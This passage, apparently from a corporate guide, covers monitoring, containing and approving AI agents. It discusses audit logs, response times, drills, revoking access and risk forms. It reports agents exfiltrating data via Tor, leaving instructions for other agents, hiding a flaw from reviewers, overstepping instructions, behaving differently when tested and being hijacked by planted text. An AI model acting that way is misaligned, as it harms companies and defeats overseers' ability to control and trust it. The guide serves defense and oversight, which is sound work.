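Cowork can send a record of every tool call to a company's own monitoring system using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. According to Clinton, each record includes the tool's name, the connector's server, the inputs, how long the call took and whether it succeeded, along with the user's identity and session details. That covers much of OpenAI's list. But the record of a successful call may not show the call's effect. For example, a record of a successful click on "submit" might not show that the agent had ordered 400 units.

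As of July 17, 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs or in its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records for audits. Clinton called this coverage an important customer need, so Anthropic may have added it since. The team should ask to see a sample record before relying on either source. It should also check that an administrator has set up the OpenTelemetry stream. Without it, a company that relied on the audit logs could find after an incident that it had no central record of the agent's actions.

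Cowork's stream includes the text of employees' prompts by default, while Claude Code sends prompts only if the company chooses to. In an investigation, prompts help show whether the agent emailed a supplier because the analyst asked it to or because of something it read. But they may also contain contract prices, or a manager's question about someone's sick leave. Storing them puts that material in a system that security staff, and perhaps an outside contractor, can search. A leak from the monitoring system could expose contracts that the team had kept in a restricted folder.

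Clinton advises settling such questions before turning on the stream. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions that reviewers need, with as little private content as possible. A company might keep records of actions for a year and prompts for 30 days, and allow access to the prompts only for a specific investigation. Leaving out prompts doesn't remove all the private text, since a tool's inputs can include the body of an email the agent drafted.

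### What the response times measure

Published response times range from half an hour to more than two months, but they measure different things.

| Published time | When the clock starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes, OpenAI's earlier internal monitor | When an agent's interaction ends | When the monitor has reviewed it |
| About one hour, AISI's July incident | When an alert reports unusual traffic | When staff have ended the runs and isolated the machines |
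| 67 days on average, insider incidents | Not specified in Clinton's account | When the organization has contained the incident |

The 30-minute figure, which SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, covers automated review. The monitor then alerts people, who still have to investigate and decide what to do. The 30 minutes also start only when an interaction ends, so an agent on a long task could do damage for hours beforehand.

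AISI's containment time of an hour was good, and its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on the morning of July 28. But the agents' unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25, about three days before it was contained. The institute's general security monitoring had detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Monitoring designed for the test itself might have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. AISI had none and is now adding some.

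The 67-day average, which Clinton cites, comes from the Ponemon Institute's 2026 report on insider risks. It covers many kinds of insider incident at ordinary organizations, whereas AISI's figure covers one incident at a specialist institute that was already running the agents as a test. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that companies contain agents faster than they contain people. Clinton uses the average to argue that a response measured in days is too slow for software. He's right, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach together averaged roughly 160 actions an hour.

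Even a response within minutes may be too slow to stop a leak. The agent in Mitiga's demonstration would have sent the credentials out long before a monitor like OpenAI's finished its review. OpenAI wrote after an incident that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". To protect the contracts, the team therefore has to rely on limits that block the transfer, and use monitoring to confirm that they work.

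Monitoring is more likely to stop an agent that must break through several barriers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to beat the Zero Energy range. Help Net Security notes that the range had no security team to respond. A team that could act within an hour of a useful alert would have had time to interrupt most of those runs, so a high cyber rating is a reason to have someone watching the alerts. The time available is shrinking, however. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, needed almost three times as long.

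A company without night staff could run its agents only during working hours. If they run overnight, an alert at 2 a.m. may go unanswered until 9, even if the software raised it immediately.

### What the vendor's monitors add

Both the customer and the vendor can monitor an agent. OpenAI looks for signs of misaligned behavior in all external use of Astra that involves tools, with a system similar to the one it uses internally. This gives some protection to customers who haven't set up their own monitoring. A vendor can also examine the model's reasoning, which a customer's records may not include, and look for patterns across many companies.

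In five months, OpenAI's earlier internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly 200 a month. It raised none at the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. At that rate, people could probably investigate every serious alert, but these figures don't measure how much the monitor missed.

OpenAI has found that Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. OpenAI regards alignment as the main way to prevent misaligned behavior and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

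The vendor also doesn't know everything a company has authorized. It can't tell from the activity alone whether the analyst's manager approved a review of 24 contracts. The company can check its own records if they include the task and its permitted files, so vendor-side monitoring doesn't replace those records.

Before relying on a vendor's monitor, the team should ask whether the monitor can stop an action or only report it afterwards. The team should also ask whether the vendor will tell the customer about an alert, and how soon, given OpenAI's long delay in reporting the Medicare breach.

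### Ending the task and revoking its access

Stopping an agent requires ending its task, so that it takes no further steps, and revoking its credentials, so that nothing can use them again. OpenAI's guide warns that neither action replaces the other, because ending a task may leave a login token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the analyst's agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and the team ends the task at 10:12. Anyone who has copied the token may be able to use it for another 48 minutes. If the team instead revokes the token but leaves the task running, the agent loses access to the service the token opens but keeps what it has already read, and it may still be able to send that elsewhere.

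A Cowork session in the cloud continues after the analyst closes her laptop. Anthropic gives administrators a switch that disables connectors for every user at once, including in active sessions. Administrators can also remove access for one group or block a single connector from making changes. The team should test whether these controls also cut off local files and the browser, and find out how to end the session itself.

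OpenAI recommends automating only narrow containment steps that the company has approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to people. It would be sensible to pause the analyst's agent automatically when it tries to contact an unapproved website, since a false alarm would delay her by only a few minutes, but not to disable every connector in the company because of one odd request.

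Responders should also look for anything the agent left behind. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, and AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to remove what the agent had left. In an office, an agent might leave a scheduled job or an email forwarding rule. If the agent ran on a temporary machine, responders should save the records they need before the machine is deleted.

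### A drill that tests both operations

In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes (IT Brew, *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*). These are opinions, but a company can test in an afternoon how well it does both.

OpenAI recommends practicing before giving agents broad autonomy, with scenarios that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the analyst's agent, the team could use a fake contract, a test website that the company owns and an account with access to nothing else:

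1. Start a harmless task that repeatedly signs in to the test website and copies a price into a file.
2. Tell the agent to upload the fake contract to a second company-owned site that is not on its approved list. Check that the network filter blocks the upload and that an alert reaches the person on duty.
3. Ask that person to work out from the records alone who started the task, which agent acted and whether any data left.
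4. End the task without changing the account. Then try the test login from another machine. If it still works, revoke it and try again, including in any session that was already open.
5. Restart the task with a new login, and revoke the login while the agent is working. Check what the agent can still read, change or send, then end the task.
6. Treat the test website's connection as compromised and disable it for this agent only. Confirm that other employees' agents still work.
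7. Restore the original file, and have the person responsible decide whether the agent may run again.

The team should measure the time from the attempted upload to the alert, and then from the alert to both the end of the task and the first refused login. If the alert takes four minutes, the task ends five minutes later and the login works for another hour, containment takes 69 minutes, even though the task ended after nine.

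How much a delay matters depends on what the agent can access. The comparison agent can reach only the model's service, so an hour's delay might be tolerable. An hour would be far too long for an agent using the analyst's everyday browser, which is logged in to her email and the company's bank. If the team can't shorten the delay, it should remove the agent's access to those logins.

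## Approving, refusing and reviewing a request

The security team can now answer the analyst, but it has two more requests to decide. A developer wants a coding agent with access to a private code repository, and a system administrator wants an agent on the workstation he uses to manage the company's network. The team needs to judge all three requests in the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and a group of six national cyber agencies each published a method between May and August 2026.

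### Three published methods

Clinton's team at Anthropic asks four questions about any proposed agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do if it misbehaves (its blast radius), and how much of its activity the company can observe. Clinton counts anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted, including outside email and public code repositories. He estimates the blast radius by multiplying scope (one file or the whole organization) by severity (an annoyance or a serious incident). He wants teams to finish with a list of conditions under which they would approve the agent, rather than a yes or no.

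It is unsafe to move quickly on a request just because the agent takes in no untrusted content. Clinton advises doing so and considers the risk specific to agents close to zero in such cases. But by his account, Anthropic's incident-response agent took in no untrusted content, only internal logs and Slack messages, and it still surprised its owners after a model upgrade by asking a second agent to write code.

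OpenAI also uses the blast radius and two other measures. The first, the reachable surface, is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The second, the maximum completed effect, is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before it needs another, independent decision.

Suppose the analyst's agent could use her everyday Chrome browser, with the company's bank and her email open. If the bank requires a second employee to approve each payment, the agent could prepare a payment but not complete it. However, it could email all 24 contracts to a competitor, and this might be the maximum completed effect.

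This is the most useful of OpenAI's measures because it shows where a control is missing. But it assumes that the agent can't get around the independent decision. A skilled agent might take over the second employee's session or exploit a flaw in the payment software. The team should therefore work out the maximum effect twice, once with every control working and once with the weakest one broken. The cyber rating doesn't change the first result, but it affects how likely the second is. Neither Clinton's questions nor OpenAI's measures cover the model's hacking skill directly.

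The agencies' method is closer to a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. They put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, announced the guidance on May 1.

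### Where the agencies are stricter

All three methods would allow the analyst's agent to collect public prices in a signed-out browser. They differ on the comparison job, in which the agent reads confidential contracts. A team using either vendor's method could approve it, because the agent can send the contracts only to the model's own service. Under the agencies' rule, the team would have to refuse, because the contracts are just as sensitive inside a sandbox.

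The agencies doubt that anyone can yet measure the risk well enough to make exceptions. They note that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent evaluations, and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They warn that agents may behave differently when tested and may act faster than people can monitor. If a company can't estimate how often an agent will fail, it makes sense to limit the damage a failure could do.

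Later events support the agencies' caution. The agencies published four months before OpenAI released Astra and before the Hugging Face breach became public. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, warned that detecting an incident after it had happened would not be enough.

The vendors mainly argue that strictness can push people toward less governed tools. Clinton expects refusals to cause shadow adoption, and OpenAI warns that controls can have this effect when they get in the way of legitimate work. Clinton adds that a company waiting for zero risk will wait forever, but that doesn't rebut the agencies, which accept low risk and recommend starting with it.

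Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when companies approve agents, and they use methods aimed at finding a way to approve them. The agencies don't benefit when an agent saves an analyst time, but they share the blame if one damages a power company. They also wrote the same advice for governments, critical infrastructure and ordinary industry, so some of it will be stricter than a furniture company needs.

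The agencies' rule is also hard to apply, because a team has to assess a task before calling it low-risk. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says researchers still need to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. He was discussing automated cyber defense, but a finance department has the same problem.

The NCSC has not kept strictly to the May rule. According to Turner, in August it recommended extra safeguards for cases where the consequences of failure exceed an organization's risk tolerance. This implies that the agency does not expect every organization to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

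A company can use the vendors' questions to assess a request and follow the agencies' rule by default. If the team departs from the rule, it should write down why, and someone with the authority to accept the risk should sign that explanation. A hospital or government department should rarely depart from the rule.

### One form for every request

The form below combines the three methods and adds the rating.

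| Question | Can a higher cyber rating change the answer? |
|---|---|
| What is the task, and would a simpler method do it? | No |
| Who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it? | No |
| What will the agent read that an outsider could have written? | No |
| What can it read, change and contact with the access it has? | No |
| With every control working, what is the worst thing it can complete before an independent decision? | No |
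| Which model will run, with what rating, safeguards and results for hijacking and overstepping? | The rating is part of the answer but doesn't predict the other results |
| If the weakest control failed, what could the agent do, and is that control strong enough for this model? | Yes, because a better hacker is more likely to break it |
| How quickly would someone notice a problem and stop the agent? | Partly, because a better hacker may need less time |

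The question about ownership comes from the NCSC's May guidance, as Infosecurity Magazine reported it. In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC says people remain accountable even when a system takes the action.

The team should start with the worst effect the agent could have when every control works. If that effect is unacceptable, the team should reduce the access or refuse the request, even if the agent's rating is low. If the worst effect is acceptable only while a particular control works, the rating helps the team judge whether that control is good enough. An approval should name the task and have an end date.

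### The analyst: approve with limits

The team refuses the analyst's first request, for agent access to her whole project folder and her everyday browser. It instead approves the separate collection and comparison jobs, with the limits already worked out for each.

Both jobs involve untrusted content. If its controls work, the collection agent could at worst falsify prices and reveal who the company buys from. The comparison agent could produce a wrong table, which the analyst might then use in a negotiation, so she checks a sample of its figures against the contracts. She is responsible for the result, her manager is responsible for the deployment, and the person on duty in security can stop it.

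Because the contracts are confidential, the comparison departs from the agencies' rule and the finance director has to sign for it. She should sign only if the company's agreement with OpenAI allows it to send such documents. A stricter company could have the analyst prepare a list of agreed prices, with numbers in place of the suppliers' names, and give the agent only that. Preparing the list takes longer, but it makes the task much closer to what the agencies would accept.

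Astra is rated Critical, so the team requires the comparison to run on a machine that is more isolated than an operating-system sandbox on her laptop. The team might allow the sandbox if the model were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High. Astra's rating is also a reason to recheck any supplier site where the agent signs in.

The rest of the approval would stay the same. Either model would get the same 27 files, with no permission to change the contracts or send email.

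Astra with stronger isolation is probably a better choice than Sol. Choosing Sol would avoid the extra isolation, but Sol had worse results for hijacking and overstepping, and renting a remote machine for an occasional price review costs little.

### The developer: approve in an isolated environment

The developer wants to run the agent on her own laptop, with command-line access, to fix bugs in a private repository. The laptop also holds her SSH keys and her logins to the company's cloud services, and an agent with her permissions could use them.

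OpenAI's guide describes a similar request, in which an agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for other people to review. The agent then finds instructions in the repository to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI expects the repository's own rules to block both changes. The agent may propose a fix but not merge it into the main code.

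The team approves the request on these terms:

- The agent works on a temporary remote machine that holds a copy of one repository and no production credentials.
- Its login can write only to its own branches (separate lines of changes), and expires when the task ends.
- It can install packages only from the company's store of approved ones, and has no other internet access except to the model's service.
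- Someone other than the developer must approve each change before it enters the main code, and the agent has no right to merge or deploy.

These terms still leave a gap, because many companies run automatic tests on every proposed change. The tests execute the agent's code on a build server, which may hold the keys for deploying software. An agent with no right to deploy could write a test that reads those keys. The company should test the agent's branches on a machine that has no secrets.

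Many companies consider their source code sensitive, so this approval also departs from the agencies' rule. The vendors have gone much further. Clinton reports that in July 2026, an internal agent system wrote more than half the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. He thinks this is safe mainly because the system works in temporary virtual machines without production keys, and a person reviews each change. Anthropic hasn't shown how many bad changes its reviewers miss, but an ordinary company can copy the design.

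A move from a High to a Critical rating would call for stronger isolation and closer review. The team might accept a container for a High model, although a container shares its host's operating-system kernel, but would require a virtual machine for a Critical one, for both the agent and the tests. A model that is better at hacking may also be better at hiding a flaw from a human reviewer, as Astra tried to do in AISI's simulation, so a security specialist should also review a Critical model's changes to login, payment and deployment code.

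The ban on merging and deploying applies at either rating. A model with no hacking skill could still take down the company's website by deploying an ordinary bug.

### The administrator: refuse and offer an alternative

The administrator wants an agent to find and disable accounts that nobody uses. His workstation holds domain-wide credentials, which let him change any account or computer on the company's Windows network. With that access, an agent could lock out every employee by running permitted commands on the wrong list of accounts.

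The team refuses the request, and would refuse it whatever the model's rating. A sandbox wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent needs the credentials to disable even one account, and a sandbox that passed them on would let it disable all of them.

Chismon's team at the NCSC has outlined a way to find the lowest-risk tasks to automate, which are often those that advise a person instead of changing a system directly. The administrator's job divides easily along these lines:

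1. He exports a list of accounts and their last login dates, without passwords or keys.
2. An agent on a separate machine, with no connection to his workstation, marks the accounts that look unused and gives a reason for each.
3. He checks the list with the employees' managers.
4. A short script that his own team wrote disables the approved accounts, up to 20 a day. It skips administrators' accounts and deletes nothing.

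The agent returns names rather than commands because a list of names is much easier for a person to check than a script. If someone on long leave loses access by mistake, the administrator can restore the account in a minute.

If the model's rating rose from High to Critical, the team would still refuse the request, but it would also have to check the company's other agents. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy even though it had a dedicated workstation for administrators, so no machine that runs a Critical-rated agent should be able to connect to the machine in this request.

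Administrators can usually install whatever they like, so they can ignore this refusal more easily than most. The team should block agent programs on these workstations with a control that no single administrator can change, and offer the alternative when it refuses the request.

### Questions for the vendor

The form depends partly on facts that only the vendor has.

| Question | What a useful answer includes |
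|---|---|
| Which configuration did you test, and is it the one we would get? | The model version, access tier, tools and safeguards |
| How often do planted instructions hijack the agent? | Separate results for browsing, email, coding and computer use, with the number of tries each attacker had |
| How often does it exceed its instructions? | Results from office tasks and from tasks that something blocks, with the product's normal settings |
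| Which safeguards are on by default, and who can change them? | What a user, an administrator and the vendor can each turn off |
| What will our logs contain? | A sample record that shows the model's name and the result of an action |
| How will you tell us about a new model, tool or rating? | Notice before the change, and a way to delay it |
| How soon will you report an incident that involves our agent or data? | A deadline in the contract |

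The answers can change after a product goes on sale. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra's default version was limited to defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and that OpenAI was blocking exploit creation "for now". OpenAI had planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to testers first and to Daybreak Blue customers later. The company should therefore ask to be told if the default version's restrictions are loosened.

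Published test results also change. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added results for the new versions. A vendor that quotes a result should also give the date of the system card it came from.

The last question is in the table because of OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach. Coordinating with affected parties is one of ten steps in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), but the document is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that train or test advanced agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticizes it for leaving victims exposed. A customer whose contract sets a reporting deadline doesn't have to rely on voluntary practices.

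Clinton suggests asking vendors which controls they can show working in the customer's own systems today, which is a better test than a questionnaire. If a vendor can't answer a question, the team should assume the answer is bad. For example, if the vendor has no prompt injection results for browsing, the team should assume that a web page can hijack the agent, and it should keep the agent's browser signed out.

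### What should trigger a review

OpenAI's checklist recommends reviewing an agent when it gains new tools, data, autonomy or execution environments. It doesn't list a new model as a reason for review, although Anthropic's incident-response agent behaved differently when only its model changed.

| Trigger | What to reassess | Access until then |
|---|---|---|
| New model, even under the same product name | The whole form | Return to the old model or pause |
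| New rating for the same model | The strength of each boundary and the speed of response | Continue only where the isolation already suits the new rating |
| New tool, connector or approved website | What the agent can reach, and the worst it can complete | Keep the addition off |
| New data or a different machine | The worst effect and the boundaries | Keep the old arrangement |
| More autonomy, such as overnight runs | Monitoring and the means of stopping the agent | Keep the old hours |
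| An unexplained attempt to cross a boundary, or a vendor's warning | The whole form | Suspend |
| The approval's end date | The whole form | Access ends unless the team renews it |

Ratings can change quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, after tests from the previous few days, the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The model was on sale 27 days later. Clinton argues that a list of risks reviewed quarterly can't keep up with such systems, and a team that met every three months might have missed both events.

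An agent can also become riskier while its model and rating stay the same. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, to Astra's system card. If a company approved Astra for work that a person starts and watches, that approval does not cover dots.

The hardest change to catch is when the vendor replaces the model with a newer one without telling the customer. If the logs include the model's name, the team can set an alert for any name it hasn't approved. For Claude Fable, the approved list should include the older Opus model that answers some requests.

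If the logs don't include the model's name, the team can run a few fixed tests every week. It might ask the agent to summarize a fake price list that contains a hidden instruction, or give it a task that requires a blocked website. A sudden change in the results is a reason to call the vendor. An upgraded model could still pass every test and behave differently elsewhere, so the team still needs the vendor to tell it about upgrades.

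### Expanding and withdrawing access

The agencies and both vendors recommend starting small. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want access and autonomy to grow in phases, and to shrink again after failures. Clinton's team enables an agent for a small group and watches the records before expanding. For the analyst's agents, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Access | Condition for moving on |
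|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake contracts and a test website, during office hours | The limits hold, and a shutdown drill meets its time target |
| 2 | Real files for one analyst, who checks every price | Four weeks in which the team can explain every blocked action |
| 3 | Other analysts with the same limits, checking a sample of prices | Each has a separate folder, and someone reviews all the alerts |
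| 4 | Overnight collection of public prices only | Someone is on call, and an alert can pause the agent automatically |

The NCSC's August advice suggests running agents in office hours first, when more people can supervise them, so overnight runs come last. The comparison job stays in office hours because it involves the contracts and nobody needs the results by morning.

Even if an agent completes a pilot of 50 similar, independent tasks without a serious incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. In OpenAI's replay, Astra had one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks. To show with the same confidence that its own agent's rate is no higher, a company would need about 4,800 tasks in a row without a serious flag.

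Few pilots are that long, so a team should decide whether to expand access mostly by testing the controls. It can check in an afternoon whether the network filter blocks an upload. OpenAI also bases expansion on evidence that the limits work. It wants teams to write down, before they give an agent more access, how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval.

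The team should suspend an agent if its records stop arriving, if it uses access outside its authority, or if its owner leaves and nobody takes over. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The team should suspend the agent in either case, but the repair depends on the cause. If the agent was hijacked, the team should look for the planted text and for other agents that may have read it. If the agent overstepped without being hijacked, the team should examine the task, the model and the boundary that the agent tried to cross.

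Near misses count too. If the analyst's comparison agent tries to open the payroll file and the sandbox stops it, the company loses nothing, but it learns that only the sandbox prevented a leak.

Before restarting an agent, the team should check that monitoring, logging, the list of approved destinations and the shutdown mechanism all work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three US agencies recommend these checks and also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before work resumes. For the analyst's agent, that could mean signatures from the finance director and the head of security. The comparison agent would then go back to the fake contracts of stage 1, while the collection agent, which has no access to the payroll file, could keep working.
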